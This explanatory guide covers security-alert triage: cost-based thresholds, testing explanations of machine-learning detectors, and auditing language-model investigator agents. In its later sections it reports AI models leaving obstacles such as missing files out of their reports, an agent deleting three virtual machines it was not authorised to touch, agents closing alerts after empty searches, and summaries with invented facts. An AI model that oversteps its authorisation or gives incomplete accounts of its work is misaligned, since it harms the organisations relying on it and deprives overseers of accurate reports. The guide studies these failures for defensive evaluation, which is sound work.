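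Severity belongs in this calculation as part of C_fn. A calibrated score supplies p, and the severity of the activity and the importance of the machine help to determine the cost of a miss. If a missed attack on an isolated test machine would cost only $200, the threshold there is about 9%, so the same score could justify dismissing an alert on that machine and escalating one on a server that manages user accounts. (Automatic blocking needs a separate threshold, because wrongly blocking someone can cost far more than a needless review.)

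Running the formula backwards also shows what an existing threshold implies about the harm of a missed attack. Closing a group of alerts of which 2% are malicious makes sense only if a missed attack is less than 49 times as bad as a needless review. Khanna and colleagues put a review at about an hour, so their 98% target implies that a missed attack is no worse than losing 49 hours of an analyst's time. At the 90.8% they got the following week, the limit is about ten hours. That might be acceptable for malware that security software has already stopped, but it's very low for an attacker who is still inside the network.

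### A simulated test of cost-based advice

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested whether a display built around this rule would improve decisions. They trained two simple detectors, a logistic regression and a random forest, on a public set of network traffic, and treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold was therefore 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09.

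Researchers compared three displays of a detector's output. The first showed only the detector's label, the second showed its raw score, and the third showed a calibrated score, a note on uncertainty and a recommendation based on the threshold. No people took part, and a fixed cutoff stood in for the analyst in each condition. A study with 40 participants was planned but had not yet been run.

| Simulated display | Escalates at | Logistic regression: missed attacks / false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks / false alarms |
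|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.5 | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| Raw score | 0.7 | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated score with recommendation | 0.09 | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

The third condition cut the total cost of errors by 83% for the logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with showing only the label. This shows how much a threshold can matter when the detector stays the same. It doesn't show that the display helps analysts, because the simulated analysts followed every recommendation. The cutoff of 0.7 for people who see raw scores was also an assumption, and with the random forest, showing raw scores led to a slightly lower cost than showing only the label.

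The experiment also doesn't show how much calibration contributed, since no condition combined raw scores with the low threshold. The note on uncertainty had no effect, because it was meant to catch alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, and the threshold of 0.09 had already escalated all of them. Attacks were also far more common in this data than on a real network, so in practice there would be many more false alarms for each attack detected.

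### Common misreadings

Most misreadings leave traces in a team's queue, its closed tickets or the vendor's test report.

| Misreading | Sign |
|---|---|
| Taking a detector's accuracy as the chance that an alert is real | In closed tickets, the share of its alerts that proved real is far below the quoted figure |
| Taking a high negative predictive value as proof that the tool misses few attacks | The figure hardly changes when someone recalculates it for a tool that flags nothing |
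| Taking severity as likelihood | Every alert from the same rule has the same number, however weak the evidence |
| Taking confidence in a verdict as the probability of an attack | "Benign, 0.95" appears above "malicious, 0.80" in the queue |
| Comparing raw scores from different tools | After a team merges two queues, nearly all of the top alerts come from one tool |
| Trusting a language model's stated confidence | The figures cluster between 80 and 100, even when searches found nothing or logs were missing |
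| Taking a target as a result | The quoted precision is the number used to set the threshold, with no later test |
| Using 50% as the cutoff for escalation | Analysts close tickets as "probably benign" without noting the cost of being wrong |

Sometimes a figure is too vague to interpret. Rapid7 (2025) advertised an alert triage tool as 99.93% accurate in a headline, but called the same number a "benign alert closure rate" in the text. If it means that the tool closed 99.93% of harmless alerts, it doesn't show how many attacks the tool also closed. If it means that 99.93% of the closed alerts were harmless, a tool that closed everything would score at least as high in any queue with no more than seven attacks per 10,000 alerts. To interpret the figure, a customer would have to ask how many attacks and harmless alerts were in the test, and how many of each the tool closed.

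## Checking the explanation of a machine-learning detector

A calibrated score shows how likely an attack is, but not which inputs raised the score. Some tools therefore list a few features next to it, such as "rare destination: +0.30". A feature is one of the facts about an event that the detector receives as input. The number beside it is an attribution, an estimate of how far that feature moved the score. The list looks like evidence of an attack, but it comes from a separate calculation about the detector, and that calculation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. (The prose that language-model agents write about their verdicts needs different checks.)

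### How SHAP divides up a score

One of the best-known attribution methods is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a formula from game theory that divides a payout fairly among players. Here, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the event's score and a baseline, usually the detector's average score.

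Suppose a program runs an encoded script (one converted into a form that people can't easily read) and connects to a destination that no other machine in the organisation contacts. The detector's scores are:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 0.10 |
| Rare destination alone | 0.30 |
| Encoded script alone | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The rare destination adds 0.20 when added first (0.10 to 0.30) and 0.40 when added after the script (0.50 to 0.90). SHAP averages the two to get a contribution of 0.30. The script adds 0.40 when added first and 0.60 when added second, so its contribution is 0.50. The two contributions sum to 0.80, the difference between the baseline and the final score.

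With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score with only those features present. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is one half for each possible S. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the score when it joins S.

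Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, an absent feature must get a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given, and someone has to choose it. Most detectors can't score an event with missing features, so SHAP software typically fills the gaps with values from a background set of events and averages the results.

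SHAP also can't try every set of features. A detector with 78 features has about 3 × 10²³ possible sets, so general-purpose versions of SHAP try a sample and estimate the rest.

### LIME, counterfactuals and readable models

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes several hundred altered copies of an event, for instance by setting random features to zero, and runs the detector on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, with copies that resemble the original counting more. A linear model is a sum with one weight per feature, and those weights are the explanation.

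A sum like this can't represent features that have a larger effect together than their separate effects added up. In the example, the destination alone adds 0.20 and the script alone adds 0.40, but together they add 0.80. If LIME ignored the copy with neither feature because it was too unlike the original, it would give the destination a weight of 0.40 and the script 0.60. Those weights fit the other three scores exactly, but they imply a score of −0.10 for an event with neither feature. SHAP's contributions of 0.30 and 0.50 do add up to 0.80, but an analyst can't tell from them that part of the increase occurs only when both features are present.

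A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have altered the verdict. With an alert threshold of 0.60, the same program would have raised no alert if its destination had been common, because it would have scored 0.50. *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework* (2021) describes a connection that a trained detector classed as normal. The detector would have classed it as an attack if three rescaled features, including the connection's duration and a rate of connection errors, had risen from zero to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03. The connection was therefore close to the boundary between the two classes, but real traffic may never have that combination of values.

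Another option is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Supporters of this approach argue that explanations added afterwards are often unreliable. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, consider readable models generally impractical in their field because the patterns in network traffic are too complex to write down by hand. Some of their results weaken that argument, since a tree with three decision points copied one neural network's verdicts perfectly, but the test data was unrealistically easy.

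*DeepWeave* (2026) is a compromise that ties a neural network to readable rules. In its developers' tests on packet data, every alert involved a rule, although the design allows the network to raise alerts alone. Some of the broader rules had a precision of only 0.59, so they count only when the network's output supports them. In those cases, an analyst can read the rule but not the network's part of the decision.

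### What an attribution leaves open

An attribution describes how the detector arrived at a score but doesn't establish what caused the event. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how easily an explanation of the score can become an explanation of the event. SHAP attributed a high score mainly to a connection's duration and its bytes per second. The paper suggests that an analyst could report large, prolonged transfers and "asymmetry in packet size", which together are "consistent with exfiltrating behavior" (data theft). A nightly backup would also fit that description. The feature cited for the asymmetry counts packets and doesn't measure their size.

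Contributions also depend on the baseline. Suppose that the background events in the earlier example all came from developers' machines that run encoded scripts. The baseline would be 0.50, the script would contribute nothing, and the rare destination would contribute 0.40, even though the event, the detector and the final score would be the same. An analyst therefore needs to know which background events the tool is comparing the event with.

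Features that carry the same information cause a different problem. Suppose the detector also receives a second field that always matches the first on whether a script is encoded, but does not use it. One version of SHAP fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. Since either script field reveals the other, both get credit, and the contributions become 0.33 for the destination and 0.23 for each script field. The destination now ranks first, and the unused field gets as much credit as the one the detector uses. Other versions fill in each feature independently. They would correctly give the unused field no credit, but they run the detector on impossible events, such as a script that is encoded according to one field and plain according to the other. *HiFi-XAI* identifies this as one reason SHAP and LIME can misrepresent intrusion detectors, where features such as packet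 size, protocol and duration are highly correlated.

Sometimes a detector's inputs are missing. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.9992 in testing on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The detector uses 78 features, but a real alert about password guessing supplied only four. The software set the others to zero, and the detector classed the attack as normal traffic. A faithful attribution would have described that calculation correctly but revealed nothing about the attack. An analyst should therefore compare the feature values with the original log before testing an explanation.

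### Four checks, in order

The order matters because an expert's opinion of a feature is useful only if the detector really relied on that feature.

**An analyst can test an explanation by changing the features it names and checking whether the score moves.** The analyst replaces those features with ordinary values and runs the detector again, then does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features. If the named features matter, changing them should move the score much more than changing the random ones. The drop in score needn't equal the contribution SHAP assigns. In the example, removing the encoded script lowers the score by 0.60, although SHAP assigns the script only 0.50, because the rare destination also adds less to the score when the script is absent.

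Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) used this test and two others in *LEMNA*, which presented one of the first explanation methods built for security. LEMNA replaces LIME's single linear model with a mixture of several and can treat neighbouring features as a group. In the second test, the researchers copied the features named in the explanation into an example of the opposite class. In the third, they kept those features and randomised the rest. If the explanation is right, the detector should give both altered examples the original verdict. One of their detectors looked for where functions begin in a program's machine code, and removing five of its 200 input features changed at least 75% of its verdicts. On a detector of malicious PDF files, LIME did no better than picking features at random.

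A year later, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six methods on four security systems and got a different ranking. LIME beat LEMNA in the removal test on all four, including a PDF detector. The researchers used their own implementation of LEMNA and different settings, which may explain some of the difference. A security team would do better to test a method on its own detector than to rely on a published ranking.

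| Method | Needs access to the detector's internals | Score remaining as top features are removed (lower is better) | Overlap of top features between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.279 |

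Integrated Gradients measures how the output responds to each feature along a path from a baseline to the event, and layer-wise relevance propagation traces the output back through the network. Both methods performed well on average across the four systems, but a customer who rents a detector from a vendor usually can't use them.

**Repeating the explanation** shows whether it is stable. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA rely on random samples, and when Warnecke and colleagues ran them three times on the same inputs, fewer than half of the top features matched on average (see the overlap column). On a malware detector with up to about 530,000 features per app, the overlap was 4% or less. Taking more samples should make the explanations more stable. A stable explanation can still be wrong, because a method that always named the same ten irrelevant features would get a perfect overlap score of 1.

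Sampling methods sometimes produce empty explanations, especially for harmless apps. For one Android malware detector, only 31% of harmless apps produced enough changes in verdict for these methods to analyze. The methods set random features to zero, which can make a malicious app look harmless but rarely makes a harmless app look malicious, so there is usually no change in verdict to explain. The explanations are therefore often missing for the verdicts that lead a SOC to close an alert.

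Comparing explanation methods can show where they disagree. Warnecke and colleagues give an example from VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. The code copied 100 characters into a space for 50. LIME highlighted the command that did the copying, while Integrated Gradients highlighted an earlier command that LIME counted as evidence against a flaw. The network may not have relied on the copying command, even though the flaw is there and a programmer would therefore prefer LIME's answer. Removing each command in turn would help to show what the network used. On VulDeePecker as a whole, the two methods did about equally well in the removal test, so neither should be preferred by default.

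Agreement between two explanation methods is weaker evidence if the methods work in similar ways. LIME and SHAP, for example, both query the detector with altered copies of the event, so they can make the same mistake.

**It helps to ask an expert whether the features could plausibly mark an attack.** In the PDF detector that Warnecke and colleagues examined, the strongest signs of malware were counts of JavaScript elements, which makes sense because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript to run an attack. In their data, JavaScript appeared in 88% of malicious files and 6% of harmless ones. The detector also used the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with malware. Even the reliance on JavaScript is a little worrying, because an attacker could avoid or disguise it.

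Researchers have since tried to make this check more systematic. Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, compared the features that explanation methods identified with those that SOC analysts considered important, and found strong agreement. *XION* (2026) instead uses published descriptions of each attack as the reference. Agreement is encouraging, but an explanation that only listed what experts expect would also do well on either test. If a feature passes the other three checks but an expert still can't see how it relates to an attack, the explanation is probably right and the fault lies in the detector.

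### Detectors that learned the wrong thing

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards a harmless verdict, because the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. When the researchers took both the harmless and the malicious apps from Google Play, recall fell from 96% to 85%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a team that watched accuracy alone might have missed the problem.

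Such patterns are spurious correlations, meaning artefacts that separate the classes in the data but have nothing to do with the security problem. VulDeePecker similarly relied on brackets, commas and particular buffer sizes, some of which occurred almost exclusively in safe code. A much simpler model that looked only at short runs of symbols found 96% of the flaws, compared with VulDeePecker's 82%, at the same false-positive rate.

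Jacobs and colleagues looked for artefacts with a tool called Trustee, which trains a small decision tree to imitate a detector's classifications across a whole dataset. They applied it to a detector with an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular public dataset of network traffic. The top of the tree used the "time to live" (TTL), a packet counter that starts at a value set by the operating system and drops by one at each router. In this dataset the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the TTL distinguished the two.

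The researchers then removed the TTL and other prominent features and retrained the detector, repeating this until only one field of the packet header was left. The detector still scored 0.990. If one field is enough for that score, the data probably contains many artefacts. On traffic from a university campus, the original detector recognised none of the 1,344 flows (connections) that another security system had flagged as denial-of-service attempts. Some of those labels may be wrong, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

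Later papers also report explanations that emphasize the TTL. In *L-XAIDS* (2025), LIME gave it a large weight when explaining why a packet was classified as normal. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) presents a detector that generates its own explanations, and treats their ranking of the minimum TTL among the top three features as a success. For a harmless example, LIME ranked it tenth and SHAP eighth. The detector's ranking may well be faithful, since most harmless traffic in that dataset has a minimum TTL of 31 and most attacks don't. But before installing such a detector, a SOC would want to know whether most of its own harmless traffic also has a minimum TTL of 31.

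Another case from Jacobs and colleagues, a detector meant to recognise VPN traffic, shows how the four checks can mislead. Trustee's tree reproduced the detector's verdicts perfectly by looking at three bytes. This worked because of a formatting difference. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had, so the same byte position held different information in each. Yet when the researchers altered those three bytes, the detector's F1 score stayed at 0.955 because it could use other shortcuts. Its performance fell to about the level of a coin flip only when they altered the first 128 bytes. An unchanged score in the removal test can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the detector has several ways to reach the same verdict. Changing related features together helps to distinguish the two.

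The expert check can fail too. Another detector had a perfect score on Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. The tree showed that the detector relied on the size of the server's largest response. Any expert would accept that feature, because the attack works by causing an oversized response. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with similarly large responses but closed each connection once the data had leaked, and the detector missed all of them. The attacker in the training data had left connections open for a long time, and the detector evidently relied on that pattern as well. Because a detector can rely on irrelevant features even when its top feature is sensible, the best test is to run it on new attacks that differ from the training data in ways that shouldn't matter.

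It also helps to compare the detector with a much simpler one. Kitsune is a network monitor made up of several neural networks, and its developers had tested it on a simulated outbreak of the Mirai malware. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that flagged any ten-second period with an unusual number of packets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack's packets, Kitsune's scores fell into the range for harmless traffic.

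Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found such spurious correlations clearly present in 20% of them. In others they couldn't tell, because nobody had tried to explain the model's decisions. Jacobs and colleagues could examine only detectors with public code and data, and they say their cases are not representative. All of these were research systems, and most are now fairly old, so they don't establish how often commercial products have the same fault. The methods have dated less than the systems, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still directs researchers to Arp and colleagues' list of pitfalls and to Warnecke and colleagues' criteria for explanations.

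Removing artefacts can take several rounds of data collection. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), a follow-up to the Trustee research, found that a new set of detectors relied on the TTL because nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic had the same value. After the researchers collected new data, the detectors relied on another shortcut, the amount of data that a server initially offers to receive. After another round of collection, the researchers found no other obvious shortcuts. They had also tried LIME and SHAP, whose results were consistent with the TTL finding but weren't enough to confirm it. A team that has only these two methods can still collect explanations for several hundred alerts and look for recurring features.

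### Explanations in analysts' terms

The top feature in a faithful explanation might be the variance of the time between packets, whereas an analyst would look for a machine that contacts the same server at regular intervals. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework meant to connect the two. A forensic module picks out the packets or connections that probably caused the alert. An explanation module then identifies which groups of features mattered, allowing the groups to overlap and differ in importance. A mapping module translates the result into terms that SOC analysts use.

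Kumar and Thing compared EXP-SEC with xNIDS, which they describe as the best existing framework. EXP-SEC did better on measures that take groups and overlaps into account, which it was specifically designed to handle, and about the same on older measures, including the removal test and stability. The results therefore don't suggest that its explanations are more faithful feature by feature. Kumar and Thing demonstrated the analyst-friendly format on one detector, which shows that explanations can be translated into that format. User studies are needed to determine whether analysts make better decisions with such displays, or with SHAP and LIME.

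The translation can also introduce mistakes. *DeepWeave* also matches its readable rules to known attack behaviour, but describes this as an analyst's interpretation, not something the system inferred. With an automatic translation, an analyst has to check each stage separately. If EXP-SEC reported regular contact with an attacker's server, the analyst should open the packets it picked out, confirm that they are evenly spaced, and check that changing the timing lowers the score. Ordinary update software also contacts its server at regular intervals, so the analyst would still have to find out who runs the server.

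## Checking the written reasoning of a language-model investigator

An LLM agent could itself look up who runs the server and then write something like "regular connections to a vendor's update server, no sign of compromise". This is easier to read than a list of features, but agents write just as fluently when a search has failed.

### From searches to a verdict

In Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow, the first call to the language model uses the alert and an overview of the logs to choose what to search for. A second call summarises the results. A third receives only the summary and returns either a verdict or a request for another round of searches.

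The model that gives the verdict never sees the logs, so it can't correct a mistake in the summary. The database queries also return at most five rows each, so "no other addresses were involved" might only mean that the other addresses were not in the first five rows.

The searches still helped a great deal. The researchers ran four models 100 times each on half an hour of logs that contained an attack. With only the alert and the overview, the models never called the attack malicious. With the searches, they did so in 81% to 100% of runs. The paper reports that the models called the attack benign without the searches, but 264 of those 400 verdicts were "uncertain". The test covered only one attack and one quiet period, so it mostly shows how consistent the models were.

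In one run, the model reported 286 failed logins for a user called "daryl" from the address 127.0.0.1 and took them as strong evidence of password guessing. An analyst can confirm the number with one search. However, 127.0.0.1 is the address a computer uses for itself, so the report doesn't identify the attacker. The analyst would have to look in other logs, such as the web server's, to find out where the guesses came from.

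A false sentence can get into a report like this in several ways. A search may fail because the agent used the wrong field name, and the agent may then report that it found nothing. A search may also run correctly on logs that don't include the machine in question. Or the model may invent a detail that fits the story. Eilertsen and colleagues' software stores how many queries ran without an error and how many returned at least one row, which helps the analyst tell a failed search from one that truly found nothing. If a tool keeps only the final report, the analyst can't tell them apart.

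Newer models still leave out such problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In a SOC, a similar omission would be a report that closes an alert without mentioning that the mail logs were unavailable. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions, and the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests.

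An agent can also act after a search fails. OpenAI described a case from a simulation of its internal traffic in which a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and killed the processes running on them.

### What agents conclude from an empty search

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH to study how agents investigate. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were related to the attack. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the SIEM for evidence, and either dismissed the alert or escalated it. The researchers used the same model, GPT-4.1, in five arrangements.

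| Arrangement | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
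| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions and revises its verdict | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest arrangement missed the fewest attacks and used less than a sixth as much text as the worst one. Some of these counts are calculated from other figures in the paper.

The agents did especially badly when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five arrangements dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing. Extra searches could make results worse because they gave the agent more chances to find nothing. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when all of its searches returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

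An empty search result is evidence only about what the agent searched for. After finding nothing, agents across the five arrangements dismissed an alert 1,148 times, and 211 of those dismissals (18.4%) were of attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so these dismissals were no more reliable than dismissing alerts at random. In a live queue with very few attacks, the same practice would still have a high negative predictive value.

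Empty searches don't explain all the failures. In 391 of the 602 missed cases, the agent found at least one record and still dismissed the alert. The alerts that led to empty searches may also have been harder to judge for other reasons. But there is some evidence that the empty results themselves mattered. On the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches came back empty more often.

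The agents also didn't look any harder before closing an alert. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

Most of the missed attacks were detectable with the searches available. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five arrangements. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any arrangement did would have caught those 199, but would also have raised 143 false alarms.

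### Asking the same model to check its work

Two of the arrangements included a review stage, and in both it introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong.

Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly did the reverse, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. If a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, Chain-of-Verification's errors are much worse.

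In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model came to the opposite conclusion without retrieving any new records, presumably with an equally fluent justification. So if a report includes a line like "on review, this conclusion is confirmed", an analyst should check whether the model ran a new search for that review, and ignore the line if it didn't.

### A separate challenger and a stricter rule for closing

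Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system that divides the work among four roles. A Strategist decides what to search for. An Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, came back empty or failed. The Strategist must then commit to a proposed verdict and cite the records that support it. An Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. Finally, a Judge either decides or sends the case back for more evidence.

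AIDA also has a stricter rule for dismissing an alert than the other arrangements do. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case, and its instructions warn that failing to find related threats is not enough on its own. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

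On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, more than any of the five simpler arrangements, but 218 of them were attack-related. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for Direct-Prompt.

A smaller experiment suggests that the Adversary and the Judge did not cause the drop in missed attacks. The researchers removed roles one at a time and ran each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related.

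| Roles used | Missed attacks (of 54) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system. In the main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly removing a false alarm. The Adversary and Judge therefore seem to have reduced needless escalations, while the drop in missed attacks came from something already in place without them. The most likely causes are the Strategist's instructions, which describe dismissal as the riskier decision and tell it to try other searches when one finds nothing, and the Executor's clear labelling of empty and failed searches. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. A SOC that mainly wants fewer missed attacks could try those stricter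 instructions first, since the Strategist alone used less than a fifth as much text as all three roles together.

The 3.1% also comes from an unusually easy set of alerts. When the attacker scanned a website for weaknesses, two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. In a real SOC, misconfigured software and broken links set off the same kinds of rule all day.

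Of the five attack alerts that did not come from scanning the website, AIDA missed four, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but they are closer to what a SOC most needs to catch. (Three of AIDA's seven misses had log entries identical to harmless ones apart from the time and process number, so more context was the only way to tell them apart.)

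In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among 337 total alerts, with two false alarms. For the attack alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, found nothing except the original alert, and proposed to dismiss the alert. The Adversary and Judge agreed because they were judging the same incomplete evidence.

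GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and late-2026 models may well miss fewer attacks. AIDA's results depended heavily on the choice of model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B missed about nine attacks in ten. A SOC should therefore measure how its own agent behaves after an empty search, and measure again when the vendor changes the model.

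### Believing another tool's reassurance

Agents also rely on reports from other tools, for example that a scanner found no weakness or that security software blocked a file. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what language models do when such reports are false. They studied code review, so the results apply to alerts only by analogy.

The researchers gave models short pieces of C and C++ code, some with a security flaw and some in which programmers had fixed it, along with notes from an analysis program. In some trials, they replaced true notes with either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code. For example, one false assurance was that line 12 checked that a number wasn't negative, but line 12 contained only the command "return -1".

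The models were much better at catching false alarms than false assurances. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Two newer models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, each lost 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and they sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the check that the note said was missing and found it.

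By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. When the researchers separately asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It evidently could detect most of the false assurances but usually hadn't checked them in its original answers. Some models behaved differently. For instance, qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms in the initial experiment, although false assurances misled it in a later one.

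The same weakness would be harmful in alert triage, where statements such as "the connection was blocked" or "the file scanned clean" are common reasons for closing an alert. One of the human analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study gave a similar reason, "action was prevented, it is OK". An agent may also find it harder to catch a false assurance than the code reviewers did, because the evidence against it is often in a log that the agent hasn't opened.

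Better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's success rate with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a fresh set of code, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been due to chance. Printing the cited line next to each note didn't help either. The most successful method used a separate request to check every claim first, then showed the model which claims the code contradicted. This raised deepseek-chat's success rate from 54% to 66% on code set aside for a final test. For qwen-plus, the improvement was half as large and could have been due to chance.

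A SOC that writes a new instruction for its agent can easily fool itself in the same way. If the team tries several wordings on last month's alerts and keeps the best one, it should test that wording on alerts it hasn't used yet.

### Whether the written reasons drove the verdict

Liu and Gao also cite earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what determined its answer, and that correct verdicts about code often come with invented or unverifiable reasons.

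Like the removal test for detectors, their own experiment changes one piece of evidence, keeps the rest the same, and measures whether the verdict changes. When a model restated a false assurance as fact and then missed a flaw it had found with true notes, its explanation was probably faithful, and the analyst could have found the mistake by checking that one claim. Other answers are harder to interpret. In 35 answers, qwen-plus disputed a false alarm, but in 14 of them it still judged the code vulnerable. Those verdicts may have had another basis, or the rejected alarm may have influenced them anyway.

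A SOC can run this test on its own agent. Suppose the agent dismisses a foreign login, and its report gives as the reason a travel record showing that the employee was abroad. The team can rerun the investigation without the record. If the agent still dismisses the login, the record wasn't necessary for the verdict. Each version needs several runs because a language model's output can vary even when nothing has changed.

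The test takes too long for routine alerts. It is more useful before a team lets an agent close a whole category of alerts, because an agent that dismisses foreign logins regardless of travel records will eventually dismiss an attacker's login.

### Mistakes in the write-up

Models can also make mistakes when they only have to summarise an investigation done entirely by people. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the full case notes and asked for a summary of two or three sentences. Analysts then read the notes and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time.

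In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They mentioned missing details in the AI summary in 35% of comparisons and factual errors in 42%, but criticised the facts in the human summary in only 4%. But the human summaries had gaps too, and analysts said the AI summary was more complete in 41% of comparisons.

Some of the errors would have changed how a reader understood the incident. One AI summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the malware's first stage had run. Another included a claim, absent from the notes, that a project's owner was working to improve security. A third stated that the team had closed a case because no action was needed, but the team had closed it for lack of data, so nobody knew whether action was needed.

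The instructions may have contributed to that last error, since one of the two example summaries in them ended with "No further action was required." They also told the model to avoid technical words and leave out dates, so some loss of detail was inevitable. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now old, and current models probably have lower error rates, but the same kinds of error are still worth looking for, especially sentences that report an inconclusive finding as proof that nothing happened.

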